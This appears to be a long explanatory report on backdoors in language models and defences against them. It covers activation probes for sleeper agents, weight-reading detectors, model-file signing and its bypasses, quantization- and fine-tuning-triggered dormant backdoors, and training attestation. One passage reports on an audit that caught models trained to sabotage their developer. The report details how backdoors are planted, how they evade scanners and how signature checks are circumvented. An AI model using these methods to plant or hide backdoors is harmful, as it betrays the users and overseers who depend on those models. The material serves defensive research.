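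A probe is a simple test on a model's activations. For *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), Anthropic built one from two short texts. In both, a person asks the model whether it is a helpful AI, and the model answers yes in one and no in the other. The researchers recorded a middle layer's activations at the end of each text and subtracted one vector from the other. They scored a new prompt by taking the dot product of this difference with the prompt's activations.

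High scores marked the prompts that would make the sleeper agent write insecure code. Researchers usually judge such a test by its AUROC, the probability that a random triggered prompt scores higher than a random ordinary one. Guessing gives 50%, and this probe reached 99.3%. Similar questions worked about as well, and the method worked on every sleeper agent Anthropic tried.

The success is almost suspicious, since neither text concerns code or the year 2024. Anthropic tried 1,000 random directions in place of the difference vector, and the best reached 95.3%. The original method found nothing on a model without a backdoor. The backdoor had evidently caused a large change in the activations that many simple tests could detect. Anthropic suspects that this may be partly due to how it inserted the backdoor. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025) likewise suggests that these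 sleeper agents may be too simple a test.

A probe of this kind flags prompts, so someone checking a downloaded file would still need a prompt that contains the trigger. It is more useful as a monitor that runs alongside the model and raises an alarm when the attacker uses the backdoor. But a probe on a middle layer can't detect an edit to the last layer, because the edited model computes the same values as the original in every earlier layer, with or without the trigger.

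Auditors can also combine several methods, as Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) did in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They tested Anthropic's own audit on five models, three of which had become saboteurs of the company through training. A person working with an automated auditing agent identified all three and flagged neither of the harmless models. Coin flips would classify all five correctly only about 3% of the time, so this was probably not luck. However, nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide their behavior, whereas a backdoor stays hidden until someone uses the trigger.

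### A language model trained to read weights

A detector that learns from examples of backdoors may recognize only the kinds it has seen. In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) avoided this by training a detector without any examples of backdoors. They fed the weights of tiny transformers, row by row, into a language model with three billion weights and taught it to answer questions such as whether a network had dead neurons. The training networks had harmless oddities, including added noise, enlarged matrices and a token that always led to the same class.

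They then tested the detector on 50 clean and 50 backdoored networks. Its AUROC was 93% on a standard backdoor. At a setting that caught 94% of the backdoored networks, it also flagged 20% of the clean ones.

They also compared the detector with a hand-designed statistic that measures unusual strength in part of the attention layer. The table shows the AUROC for four types of attack.

| attack | hand-designed statistic | trained detector |
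|---|---|---|
| standard | 93% | 89% |
| adjusted to make such statistics look normal | 80% | 82% |
| trigger at the end, which mostly bypasses attention | 52% | 74% |
| much weaker backdoor | 45% | 77% |

The trained detector did fairly well against all four attacks. The statistic did slightly better against the one it suited but was useless against two others. The weaker backdoor typically worked only 40–90% of the time.

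Even the trained detector depends on what it learned in training. Kabra and colleagues built a second detector from parts of a language model they had taught to simulate tiny transformers from their weights. This detector reached 97% on the standard attack but only 50% on the weaker one, no better than guessing.

The networks in these experiments had about 2,000 weights each. A language model with seven billion weights is 3.5 million times larger. Kabra and colleagues say that feeding in all the weights becomes impractical beyond a few million. They suggest compressing the weights first, but nobody knows whether the signs of a backdoor would survive.

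### The best possible attacker and the usual one

Microsoft's scanner caught 88% of the fixed-phrase backdoors and flagged no clean models, which is an advantage of 88 percentage points in the terms of Goldwasser and colleagues' undetectability theorems. This result contrasts with their conclusion from the theorems that detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible, and that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted party must accept the risk.

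The theorems and the experiments are consistent because they concern different attackers. The theorems prove that at least one way of planting a backdoor defeats every efficient detector. Refuting them would require a detector that works however the attacker planted the backdoor. The scanner works against attackers who fine-tune a model on many examples with the same trigger.

Goldwasser and colleagues expected poisoned training data to be detectable because existing statistical tests find its traces. It therefore probably can't meet their definition of white-box undetectability. They thought it plausible that some of Hong and colleagues' handcrafted backdoors meet the definition, although nobody has proved this.

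How much a scanner helps therefore depends on which method attackers use. Suppose a site hosts 100 backdoored models, 90 made by fine-tuning and 10 by direct edits, which the scanner misses entirely. It catches about 79 of the 100. If attackers read the paper and switch to an even split, the same scanner catches about 44.

Switching would cost attackers little, since DeepSeek Flash wrote its backdoors for an average of $1.74 each. An attacker can also run the scanner on a model before publishing it to see whether it passes. Scanning is still worthwhile because some attackers will reuse old methods, and others will poison a model through its training data without access to its weights. But a detection rate measured on known attacks is a poor estimate of the rate against attackers who try to evade the scanner.

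### Defenses that skip detection

A defender can sometimes make a backdoor useless without finding out whether it exists. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none.

The averaging defense by Goldwasser and colleagues, which adds random noise to the input, is an example. Suppose a loan classifier gives each application a score from −1 (reject) to 1 (approve), and the bank averages the scores for all amounts within $100 of the request. In the earlier toy example, a customer requested $7,000.20 instead of $7,000 to set off the backdoor. The ranges around these two amounts overlap by 99.9%, so the extra 20 cents can now change the average score by at most 0.002.

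This guarantee holds for any model, even one designed maliciously, but it doesn't stop an attacker who can change the request by $500 unnoticed. Averaging also blurs any strict rule, such as a cutoff at exactly $7,000. The bank can check how much this matters by measuring the averaged model's accuracy on real applications.

The methods by Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, which question the model at random inputs, don't depend on the size of the attacker's change. One of them applies when the correct answer is close to a linear function, as the price of a house might be for a limited range of houses. To price a particular house, the user

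1. picks a random point among the possible houses and draws a line from the house in question through it,
2. picks another point on the line, using a rule that makes this point uniformly random too when considered alone,
3. asks the model for both prices and extends the straight line between them back to the house in question.

The user repeats this many times and takes the median. The attacker can make the model misprice a few chosen houses, but random questions will rarely be about those houses, so most estimates will be unaffected.

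But extending a line magnifies small errors. Suppose the correct price is 100 everywhere on the line, and the model answers 100.1 at distance 10 and 99.9 at distance 11. The line through these points gives 102.1 at distance zero, so an error of 0.1 becomes 2.1. With more features, the random points tend to be far from the house and close together, which magnifies errors further. To guarantee an error of at most $1,000 with ten features, the theorem requires a model that is accurate to within $5 on nearly all houses. The attacker can still choose where the answer falls within the remaining error.

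Another method works for yes-or-no inputs and simple rules, such as shallow decision trees. It queries the suspect model to find which combinations of inputs matter, then uses trusted examples to measure how much each combination matters. Any sufficiently accurate model leads to the same combinations, so the attacker can't influence the result.

Both methods require that the correct answers follow a simple rule, that the inputs follow a known distribution, and that the model is accurate on average. The user generally has to take the simple rule on trust, but can test the accuracy with a modest number of labeled examples. If the rule is simple enough, the user may be able to learn it directly, without the suspect model, although the method for linear functions at least saves the cost of collecting labeled data.

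Nobody has such a guarantee for language models, but removing the largest pieces of a matrix, as Youssef and colleagues do, is a rough equivalent. On Llama 3, removing one piece restored the original next word in 5% of cases, and removing 15 restored it in 80%. The treated models did about as well as the edited ones on six standard language tests, so a user who knew which matrix to treat could apply the treatment as a precaution. It relies on the edit being among the largest pieces of the matrix. ROME edits typically are, but an attacker could try to avoid this.

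## Signing and hashing model files: what a match proves

A scanner has to find an unknown backdoor, often without a clean copy of the model. If the producer's release is clean, a user can avoid this problem by checking that the downloaded file is identical to the release. Hashes and signatures make this check possible, but producers and users first have to agree on what to hash, what to sign and how to tell whose signature it is.

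The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has published a standard for signing model files. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny et al., April 2025) announced a free tool that signs and verifies models. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens et al., June 2025) set out the signature format. The project's leaders work at Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer. Version 1.1.1 of the tool, released in October 2025, is still labeled "alpha".

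### From a folder of files to one signature

A model usually arrives as a folder containing the weights, a configuration file, and a tokenizer, which splits text into tokens and gives each one a number. The tool hashes every file and writes a manifest, which lists each file's path and digest. Here is one with made-up digests, cut to eight characters.

| path | digest |
|---|---|
| config.json | 5c1e90ab |
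| tokenizer.json | e07b42d9 |
| model-1.safetensors | 19af6c33 |
| model-2.safetensors | b8d2057e |

The producer signs the manifest, so one signature covers the whole folder. The signature goes in a separate file, so the model's files don't change.

The small files matter because an attacker can change a model's behavior without touching its weights. Swapping the numbers for "safe" and "unsafe" in the tokenizer would make the model read each word as the other. The model's signature doesn't cover the program that runs the model, which usually comes from somewhere else. Ngo and colleagues put their signature backdoor in that program.

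To verify a model, the tool first checks the signature on the manifest. It then hashes the files again and compares the results with the signed list, as Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) explains. The two lists differ if anyone has altered, removed or renamed a file. The user should verify the model before loading it, and should not load it if the check fails.

### Short-lived keys and a public log

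A producer can sign with an ordinary secret key, but then has to guard that key for years. By default the tool uses Sigstore, an open-source project that runs public signing services, and the producer keeps no key at all. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes the process:

1. The producer's training program, or an employee, logs in through an identity provider such as Google or GitHub.
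2. Sigstore's certificate authority issues a certificate that ties a new public key to that identity. It lasts about ten minutes.
3. The producer signs the manifest with the matching secret key and throws the key away.
4. The signature and certificate go into a public log, which anyone can read and to which Sigstore only ever adds entries.

The log also shows that the producer signed while the certificate was still valid, so users can check the signature years later.

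Users can confirm that the log contains an entry without downloading the whole log. Suppose it has four entries, A, B, C and D. The operator hashes each one, hashes the results in pairs (A with B, C with D), and hashes those two results together to get the root, which the operator signs. To show that C is in the log, the operator supplies the hash of D and the combined hash of A and B. The user hashes C, uses the supplied hashes to recompute the root, and checks that it matches the signed root. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to this proof, so a log with a billion entries needs about 30 hashes, or less than a kilobyte.

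The log makes it visible when a rogue insider releases models under the company's name, but it doesn't prevent the release, although Sigstore presents it as a way to do so. Somebody at the company has to watch for unexpected entries under its identity, which is an instruction to signers in the tool's own documentation. If an insider alters the weights just before the company's normal signing run, the resulting entry looks like any other.

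Sigstore proposes that model-sharing sites such as Hugging Face and Kaggle verify a model's signature when someone uploads it and show the result on the model's page. Users could then rely on the site or run the check themselves. Relying on the site is more convenient, but an attacker who controls the site could show a false result.

### One neuron and a full retraining

DeepSeek Flash planted a backdoor in Llama-3.2-1B by rewiring a single neuron, the smallest such edit to a language model described so far. Liu and colleagues counted 6,144 changed numbers, which at two bytes each come to about 12 kilobytes in a file of roughly 2.5 gigabytes.

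In a good hash function, every bit of the digest depends on every bit of the file. Adding a period to "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" changes the start of its SHA-256 digest from d7a8fbb3 to ef537f25. Any change to the input gives each of the digest's 256 bits about an even chance of flipping, so 128 flip on average, with a standard deviation of 8. In about 95% of cases, between 112 and 144 bits flip, whether the edit rewires one neuron or retrains all 1.2 billion weights.

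Liu and colleagues needed thousands of reviews, each in six versions, to measure what their edits did. A hash comparison would have detected every edit without running the model. The manifest also shows which file differs, so someone who still has the original can compare the two files number by number. A hash mismatch does not show how large or harmful the change was.

### Hashing a terabyte

SHA-256 processes a file in 64-byte blocks, and each step needs the result of the one before, so extra processor cores can't speed up a single hash. A one-terabyte file has about 15.6 billion blocks. If one core hashes a gigabyte a second, the file takes about 17 minutes.

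To use more cores, the tool can cut files into pieces, called shards, and give each piece its own entry in the manifest. With one-gigabyte shards, a terabyte needs 1,000 digests, which take up only 32 kilobytes. The time is then

size / min(number of cores × speed of one core, speed of the drive)

The table assumes one gigabyte a second for each core.

| cores | unlimited drive | drive that reads 5 gigabytes a second |
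|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 minutes | 17 minutes |
| 8 | 2 minutes | 3 minutes 20 seconds |
| 32 | 31 seconds | 3 minutes 20 seconds |

With eight cores or more, the slower drive limits the hashing speed. The computer has to read the whole file to load the model anyway, so hashing it during loading adds little time. Downloading the model over a one-gigabit connection takes more than two hours, and a single core can easily hash the data as fast as it arrives.

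Checking a model file's hash or signature takes very little work compared with the millions of random tests needed to find a one-in-a-million behavior, so effort is a poor reason to skip it.

### Why the undetectability theorems do not apply

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that no efficient algorithm can distinguish some backdoored models from clean ones, even with access to all the weights. A hash comparison still detects these backdoors if the attacker inserted them after the producer signed the file.

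The auditor in the theorems receives one model and has to decide whether an honest or a dishonest process produced it. Training involves random numbers, so many honest models are possible, and the attacker only has to produce something that could pass for one of them. Verifying a file is easier, because the verifier holds the digest of one particular honest model and only has to check whether the file is that model. The verifier can do this without recognizing a backdoor or knowing that backdoors exist.

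To get a backdoored folder past the check, an attacker would have to either alter a file without changing its digest, which requires a second preimage, or change the signed manifest and forge a valid signature for it. By NIST's formula, finding a second preimage for a one-terabyte file takes about 2^222 steps. In Goldwasser and colleagues' terms, the check has an advantage of practically 100 percentage points against every later edit, including kinds of edit nobody has invented yet.

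Whether a signature check helps against a backdoor depends on when the attacker added it. If the contractor Snoogle signs the loan classifier after adding the backdoor, the check offers no advantage, and the theorems apply in full.

Maruseac and colleagues write that successful verification confirms a model as "untampered and authentic". "Untampered since signing" would be more accurate.

### Ways around a valid signature

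An attacker may not need to forge a signature, because an attacker with a look-alike account, such as PoisonGPT's, can sign their own files. The tool therefore makes users state whose signature they expect, and according to its documentation, verification has no sensible default. Copying the expected identity from the page that offers the model doesn't protect against this, because the attacker wrote that page. Users have to get the identity from another source, such as the producer's website or a list their company maintains.

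An attacker can also leave the signature out, which works if the user's software loads unsigned models with only a warning or no warning. Software can prevent this by refusing unsigned models, but that rule is hard to adopt while many useful models have no signature.

Attackers can also steal the means to sign. The tool lets producers keep a long-lived key in a separate hardware device, so that malware on the signing computer can't copy it. Sigstore's certificates last only ten minutes, which leaves less to steal, but anyone who takes over the account or program that requests them can sign as the producer. *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* (Nesbitt, 2026) describes a December 2024 attack on Ultralytics, which makes image-recognition software. The first malicious releases came from the project's own release system with valid signed statements of their origin, so a user who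 checked them would have accepted them. The attackers uploaded a later batch with a stolen password-like token, and the lack of signed statements on those releases helped investigators sort the two batches afterward.

On December 3, 2026 the security company Chainguard disclosed a flaw that made a brief theft permanent. According to Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048*, someone who stole a single login token could go on signing under the victim's name forever. The flaw involved Ed25519, a signature scheme whose keys are points on an elliptic curve. A signature has two parts, R and S, and is valid if

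S·B = R + h·A

where B is a fixed point, A is the public key and h is a number calculated partly from the message. The curve has one point that behaves like zero when added to others, and Sigstore accepted it as a public key. With that point as A, the term h·A is zero whatever the message is. The message then drops out of the equation, so one fixed signature is valid for every file.

The thief could also get around the ten-minute limit. The limit depends on a timestamp showing that the signature existed while the certificate was valid, and a signature that fits every file can be reused with its old timestamp. Sigstore's developers fixed the flaw on November 22, the day Chainguard reported it. One of the fixes was to Sigstore's Python library, which the model-signing tool depends on, so users of the tool should check that they have the update.

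Old signatures can cause trouble even when nobody has stolen the signing key. Suppose a producer finds that poisoned data put a backdoor in version 1 of its model, and releases a clean version 2. An attacker who controls a download server can keep serving version 1 with its original signature, which is still valid. To prevent this, the producer can sign a short statement that names the current version and expires after, say, a week. The user's software then rejects expired statements and never accepts a lower version number than it has already seen. The 2025 signing format doesn't do this by itself. Maruseac and colleagues list the model's version among the details they hope to add.

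The last gap is the time between verifying a file and loading it. If a server verifies a model at 9:00 and loads it from shared storage at 9:05, an attacker has five minutes to replace the file. The server should copy the model to a place where nobody else can write, then verify and load that copy. Better still, it can read the file into memory once, hash those bytes and use the same bytes as the model. Neither method detects later changes in memory, such as when an attacker flips individual bits of the loaded model.

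### Quantized and fine-tuned copies

Many people quantize a signed model (store its weights at lower precision), convert it to another format or fine-tune it before running it. The original signature does not match the resulting file.

The producer can avoid part of the problem by also signing popular quantized versions. Users can verify the original and convert it themselves. If a third party publishes a converted copy and names the program and settings, anyone can repeat the conversion on the signed original and compare digests. This works only if the program always gives the same output for the same input. Fine-tuning is much harder to repeat exactly.

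But an honest conversion of a correctly signed file can still produce a harmful model, if whoever made the original planned for it. Suppose a trigger sets 100 of a neuron's inputs to 1, and the attacker has given 49 of those inputs a weight of 0.51 and the other 51 a weight of −0.49. The neuron's total is

49 × 0.51 − 51 × 0.49 = 0

so the trigger does nothing. Now a user rounds the weights to whole numbers. Each 0.51 becomes 1, each −0.49 becomes 0, and the total jumps to 49.

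Rounding an ordinary model doesn't have this effect because the errors mostly cancel. If each error is random and lies between −0.5 and 0.5, the total error over 100 weights has a standard deviation of about 2.9. The attacker's total error of 49 is about 17 times as large. The attack only requires each weight to be on the right side of a rounding boundary, so the attacker could vary the values widely to make them look less regular than in this example.

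A tester who examined the original could try the exact trigger and see no effect. Someone who repeated the conversion would get the same digest and be wrongly reassured. The attacker has to guess which rounding method people will use, but a few methods are popular enough to give the attacker a reasonable chance of guessing correctly.

Fine-tuning can activate a backdoor in much the same way. *Dormant Backdoor* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) describes a model that behaves almost like a clean one until its user trains it further on clean data. The attacker can't know what that data will be, so they simulate the user's fine-tuning on substitute data. They then adjust the weights they will publish and the trigger together, aiming for a trigger that has no effect before the simulated training but works after it. Earlier attacks of this type assumed that the attacker had access to the user's data. The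 researchers report that their attack works across various datasets and fine-tuning methods, and that the published model can evade existing detectors.

Fine-tuning is a common precaution against backdoors. When Hong and colleagues tested it as a way to remove them, it at least did no harm, but here it completes the attack. Users should therefore test and scan the file they will run, and not assume that a clean result for the original carries over. An unknown trigger is still hard to find, but it does work in that file.

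### Which signature scheme to use now

The December 2026 warnings about cryptography concern signatures more than hashes. The US National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of national security systems to inventory their public-key algorithms, the kind that signatures use, and to speed up the move to post-quantum ones. Valsorda points out that the NSA's list of algorithms to look for includes Ed25519 and every elliptic curve except the larger P-384 and P-521, which implicitly covers P-256, one of the most widely used curves. The list doesn't include RSA.

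In January 2026, Trail of Bits' *Building cryptographic agility into Sigstore* reported that most of Sigstore was fixed to ECDSA signatures on P-256. The model-signing tool's documentation gives a sample command for producers who would rather use their own key, and that command also creates a P-256 key.

It is unclear how worried they should be. The NSA does not call any of the listed algorithms broken in its guidance, and none of them had been approved for national security systems to begin with (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Experts say there is no evidence that AI has cracked modern encryption (Geller, 2026, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*). But Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, said that his company had been briefed and that people should assume the problem affects anything using RSA or elliptic curves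 (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed that the discovery is new and valid but would not name the algorithms. Its technology chief told reporters that there was no immediate threat and that he did not expect criminals to be able to use the discovery (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

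An attacker who worked out the secret key of Sigstore's certificate authority could issue themselves a certificate in any producer's name. This would not affect a user who compares the model file's SHA-256 digest with one they got directly from a trusted source, since that comparison involves no signature.

Official guidance gives signers some time to switch to quantum-resistant signatures. The NSA suggests 3,072-bit RSA or P-384 as a stopgap where a post-quantum scheme isn't available yet. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that new purchases for US national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from January 1, 2027. Other US agencies have until 2031 to switch the signatures on their most important systems, and Britain wants its highest-priority systems switched by the end of 2030. The stopgaps won't last long, because NIST's final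 plan deprecates RSA and elliptic curves of every size after 2030, according to *The Post-Quantum Transition, Protocol by Protocol* (Stevens, 2026).

A model producer can act sooner. Leaving P-256 is easy because the signing tool accepts P-384 keys held in hardware, but moving to a post-quantum scheme takes more work. Sigstore (2025) added ML-DSA, the main post-quantum scheme, to its format so that people could experiment, but said its public service would wait for well-tested software. *Quantum Proofing Sigstore* (Conner, May 2026) demonstrated three ways to protect the log and the certificates. In all three, the signature on the file remains conventional unless the signer also switches to a post-quantum key.

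Signature size is one reason for the delay. In the versions Conner compares, an ML-DSA signature is 3,309 or 4,627 bytes, versus about 72 for P-256, so a log that holds many signatures becomes much larger. But the extra few kilobytes make no difference to someone signing a terabyte of weights.

Model producers could therefore be more cautious than most signers. ML-DSA depends on the difficulty of lattice problems, and Anthropic said after its November 2026 results that it was "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics over the long run. NIST has also standardized SLH-DSA, whose signatures are on the order of ten kilobytes and rely only on hash functions. Anyone who checks a manifest already relies on a hash function, so using SLH-DSA adds very little that they must trust. Sigstore chose ML-DSA for its smaller signatures, but a producer could sign each model with both schemes and tell users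 to require both.

Users also have to stop accepting the old signatures. Valsorda warns that authentication is secure only after the last vulnerable key is gone. If a user's software still accepts P-256, an attacker who breaks P-256 can remove the new signatures and forge a P-256 signature.

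## Proving how a model was trained

A signature on a model file can't rule out a backdoor that someone planted before the signing. Ruling one out takes evidence about the training itself, which Mithril Security promised to supply when it published PoisonGPT.

### What AICert promised and what Mithril released

In July 2023 Huynh and Hardouin announced AICert, a tool that would issue ID cards for models, with cryptographic proof of the data and code used to train them. They had considered a simpler check, rerunning the training and comparing the weights, but rejected it because randomness in GPUs and software makes an exact repeat practically impossible, and because rerunning a large model's training often costs too much.

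A year later Mithril released the tool with support from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, but it did less than Mithril had promised. Millet writes in *AICert v1.0* that it covered only fine-tuning. Aguirre and Millet (2024) add in *Verifiable Training of AI Models* that it needed Microsoft's Azure cloud and publicly available data, and that no third party had audited it. Mithril Security's *Welcome to AICert!* warns against using it in production.

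AICert relies on a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component found in most servers. A TPM keeps hashes in special registers, and software can't simply write a chosen value into one. It can only submit a new item, called a measurement, and the TPM then updates the register:

new value = hash(old value, measurement)

The machine measures its firmware when it starts, then the operating system, the training program and data, and finally the finished weights. The final hash depends on all of these items and their order. The TPM signs it with a key that never leaves the module. A verifier who knows the expected measurements can repeat the hashing and check the signature.

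To fine-tune a model, Mithril Security's software starts a virtual machine with a known operating system, verifies it while setting up the connection, and sends the training settings. It gets back the model and the signed report.

AICert would not have helped much against PoisonGPT. A user who insisted on a certificate would have rejected the edited model, but also the original, which EleutherAI had trained without AICert. An attacker could also have obtained a genuine certificate by fine-tuning GPT-J on sentences falsely claiming that Gagarin landed on the moon. The certificate would correctly give the hash of those sentences, and the user would have to read them to notice the problem.

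Aguirre and Millet nonetheless write that a verifier can confirm that fine-tuning "did not introduce any backdoors", but later in the same article they concede that the project has yet to address poisoned datasets. Mithril states more accurately in its documentation that AICert doesn't inspect the code or data for threats, so someone else must check them.

### Training inside protected hardware

A TPM records what a machine loaded, but it doesn't protect the machine's memory during training. AICert uses a virtual TPM supplied by the cloud provider, so users also have to trust the provider.

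A trusted execution environment offers more protection. The processor encrypts the memory of a virtual machine so that even the owner of the physical machine can't read or alter it. Recent NVIDIA GPUs extend this protection to their own memory. In the process that *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes, the processor signs a measurement of the virtual machine, the GPU signs a report on itself, and the GPU releases its encryption keys only after both pass verification.

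*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) used such a system to attest to the training of language models. Large datasets don't fit in protected memory, so they stay on an ordinary disk, where an attacker could change them at any time. The system therefore hashes each record as the training program reads it. Because the program reads records in random order, the system combines the hashes in a way that doesn't depend on the order.

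Suppose three records hash to 3, 5 and 7. The system multiplies these numbers, divides by 11 and keeps the remainder, which is 6 whatever order the records are in. If an attacker replaces the last record with one that hashes to 8, the remainder becomes 10. The real system uses a 2,048-bit prime instead of 11.

Training GPT-2, with 124 million weights, took 425 minutes with these measurements and 401 without them. For fine-tuning models of up to eight billion weights, the overhead was at most 2.27%. The baseline in both comparisons is a machine with its protections already on, so these figures exclude the overhead of the protections themselves.

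Chantasantitam and colleagues assume that Intel's and NVIDIA's hardware works as designed, and they exclude physical attacks. That is a major limitation when the suspect is the model's producer, who may have physical access to the machine.

### Replaying part of the training

A trainer can also keep a detailed record and let others check parts of it, which needs no special hardware. Jia and colleagues proposed this in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021). The trainer regularly saves the weights and notes which data it used between saves. A verifier reruns some of these intervals and checks that the results are close to the saved weights. The verifier can't require an exact match because the same calculation gives slightly different results on different GPUs.

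Jia and colleagues wanted to settle disputes over who had trained a model. Their typical attacker is a thief who wants to produce a convincing training record with less computation than training requires. A producer hiding a backdoor is in a stronger position because they really did train the model and only need to disguise one change.

Attackers can exploit the tolerance for small differences. *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) describes an attacker who starts with the finished weights, invents the earlier ones, and slightly alters the training data so that each rerun ends close enough to the next invented set to pass. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) examines records that pass even though they include steps no honest training could produce. To save effort, verifiers mainly check the largest updates, so an attacker can make those honestly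 and cheat in the smaller ones.

Other researchers have tried to prove what data a model was trained on. A language model temporarily memorizes its most recent training examples, so a verifier can test whether each saved copy does unusually well on the data it was supposedly just trained on. But Liu and Sharma (2026) point out in *Training Witnesses* that a model can pass this test for all the declared data and still have been trained on some undeclared data.

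In one method, the training software records a fingerprint of the weights at every step and replays a random selection of steps. On a model with two billion weights, this increased training time by at most 19%. The fast version relies on a scrambled program and assumes the trainer cannot tamper with it. This is a strong assumption because the trainer controls the whole machine.

Random replay works best against trainers who falsify many steps. If the software replays each training step with a probability of 1%, a trainer who falsifies 500 steps escapes detection less than 1% of the time. But a direct weight edit needs only one false step, which escapes detection 99% of the time.

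### Making training repeatable to the last bit

A tolerance is needed because computers round numbers. *DASH* (2026) gives the example of (10⁸ + 10⁻⁶) − 10⁸. In single precision, a common number format, the result is 0 because rounding the first sum removes the small number. Subtracting the large numbers first gives the correct 10⁻⁶. GPUs add thousands of numbers in parallel, in an order that can vary from run to run, so the result can vary too.

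Fixing the order on one type of machine adds fairly little overhead. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (2026), put it at 1.6–8.2% for a model with seven billion weights on eight GPUs, although *DASH* reports throughput losses of up to 37.9%. At least one major developer already does this. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), the software that trained DeepSeek-V4 is deterministic from end to end. Huynh and Hardouin's first objection to rerunning the training is therefore out of date, but their objection about cost still applies.

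Getting identical results on different types of hardware takes more computing. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, trained a model with 1.61 billion weights on 400 billion tokens so that anyone can repeat any step exactly, on anything from a data-center GPU to a laptop. They fixed the order of every sum, the order of the data and how the machine generates random numbers. Training this way took about five times as much computing as usual. They published the data, the code, a hash for every step and a copy of the weights for every 100 steps.

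One GPU of the kind they used would need about two and a half years to replay the whole run, judging by the speed they measured on a single machine. A thousand volunteers with one GPU each could do it in about a day if they divided up the 80,957 steps. If they instead picked steps at random and made 80,957 replays in total, they would miss about 37% of the steps, and a trainer can hide a weight edit in any single step.

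### Zero-knowledge proofs

Donaghy and colleagues had to publish everything, which most companies won't do. A zero-knowledge proof lets a trainer show that a computation was correct without revealing the weights or data. The verifier can check the proof in seconds without repeating the computation.

Producing the proof is the hard part. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that training is much harder to prove than a single answer from a finished model, because training takes far longer, involves randomness and builds each step on the one before. *zkDL* (2023) reports proofs in under a second per step, but for a network with only ten million weights. Kaizen, which also links the steps into one short proof, takes about 15 minutes per step on a network of similar size.

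*zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) handles models with up to 13 billion weights by proving a kind of fine-tuning that needs less computation. This method leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small matrices that the model adds to them. Proving one step on one example took 249 seconds for the slowest model, plus 554 seconds to commit to the values involved. At that rate, one pass through 52,000 examples would take about 16 months. Chantasantitam and colleagues fine-tuned an eight-billion-weight model with attestation on a dataset of that size in about four and a half hours.

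*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer system that looks much faster, taking 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion weights. It is described as a proof of training, but it proves how a secret model scored on a behavioral test. The trainer first commits to the weights, the auditor then picks test questions, and the trainer proves the model's score on them. This stops the trainer from swapping in a different model for the test, but it would miss a backdoor for the same reason that any other benchmark would.

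The table shows the largest model in each of these experiments. The figure for proof-of-learning refers to the original tests on image classifiers.

| method | largest model (weights) | cost |
|---|---|---|
| proof-of-learning | about 25 million | rerunning selected steps |
| random replay with fingerprints | 2 billion | up to 19% more time |
| exact repeatability on any hardware | 1.6 billion | about 5 times the computing |
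| protected hardware, full training | 124 million | 6% more time |
| protected hardware, fine-tuning | 8 billion | about 2% more time |
| zero-knowledge, ordinary training step | 10 million | 1 second to 15 minutes per step |
| zero-knowledge, small added matrices | 13 billion | up to 13 minutes per example |

Nobody has proved the full training of a leading language model by any of these methods. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think it is possible with an overhead of 2–10% for the trainer, and they estimate that a working prototype would take about three years. In their design, the trainer publishes hashes of intermediate results during training, and an independent device records the traffic between machines. An auditor then picks random steps, and the trainer has to prove only those. The design doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning or mixture-of-experts architectures, which use only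 some of a model's weights for each token, and many leading models depend on both.

### Who chooses the random numbers

A complete proof of training may still leave room for a backdoor if it doesn't cover how the trainer chose the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues describe how a contractor, Snoogle, could hide one in a Fourier network through its choice of those numbers, and they consider three remedies.

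The simplest option is for the bank to supply the random numbers. It can send a short seed, from which a public algorithm generates all the random numbers used in training. The bank should send the seed only after Snoogle has committed to the program and the data, since otherwise Snoogle could tailor the data to the seed.

Alternatively, Snoogle could choose the numbers and prove that it sampled them correctly. Protected hardware is one way to do this. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) describes a system for training with added random noise, in which a protected processor generates the noise and an ordinary GPU does most of the other work. The protected processor checks the GPU's work by recomputing a random selection of its results.

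The bank and Snoogle could also generate the numbers together, so that neither has to trust the other. Snoogle picks a random string and sends the bank a hash of it. The bank replies with its own random string, and Snoogle reveals the string it picked. They combine the two bit by bit, writing 0 where the strings agree and 1 where they differ. If Snoogle picked 1011 and the bank picked 0110, the result is 1101. Snoogle had to choose before seeing the bank's string, and the bank couldn't work out Snoogle's string from the hash, so the result is random as long as one of them was honest. Real strings must be much longer, or the bank could find Snoogle's by hashing every possibility. If Snoogle refuses to reveal its string, the bank should treat that as cheating.

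A public seed makes it much harder to hide a backdoor in a model's random values, even if the trainer chose the seed. Donaghy and colleagues derived all the randomness in their run from the seed 42. Suppose Snoogle had to do the same for the Fourier network that Collins and colleagues built, which had 1,200 hidden neurons. For any given key, an honestly drawn neuron has about a 0.2% chance of fitting the backdoor as closely as the neurons in that network did. The chance that all 1,200 fit is less than one in 10^3000, so Snoogle could not realistically find such a seed by trial and error. Trying seeds could still help a trainer who wants something less demanding, such as a favorable order for the training data.

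### Honest training on poisoned data

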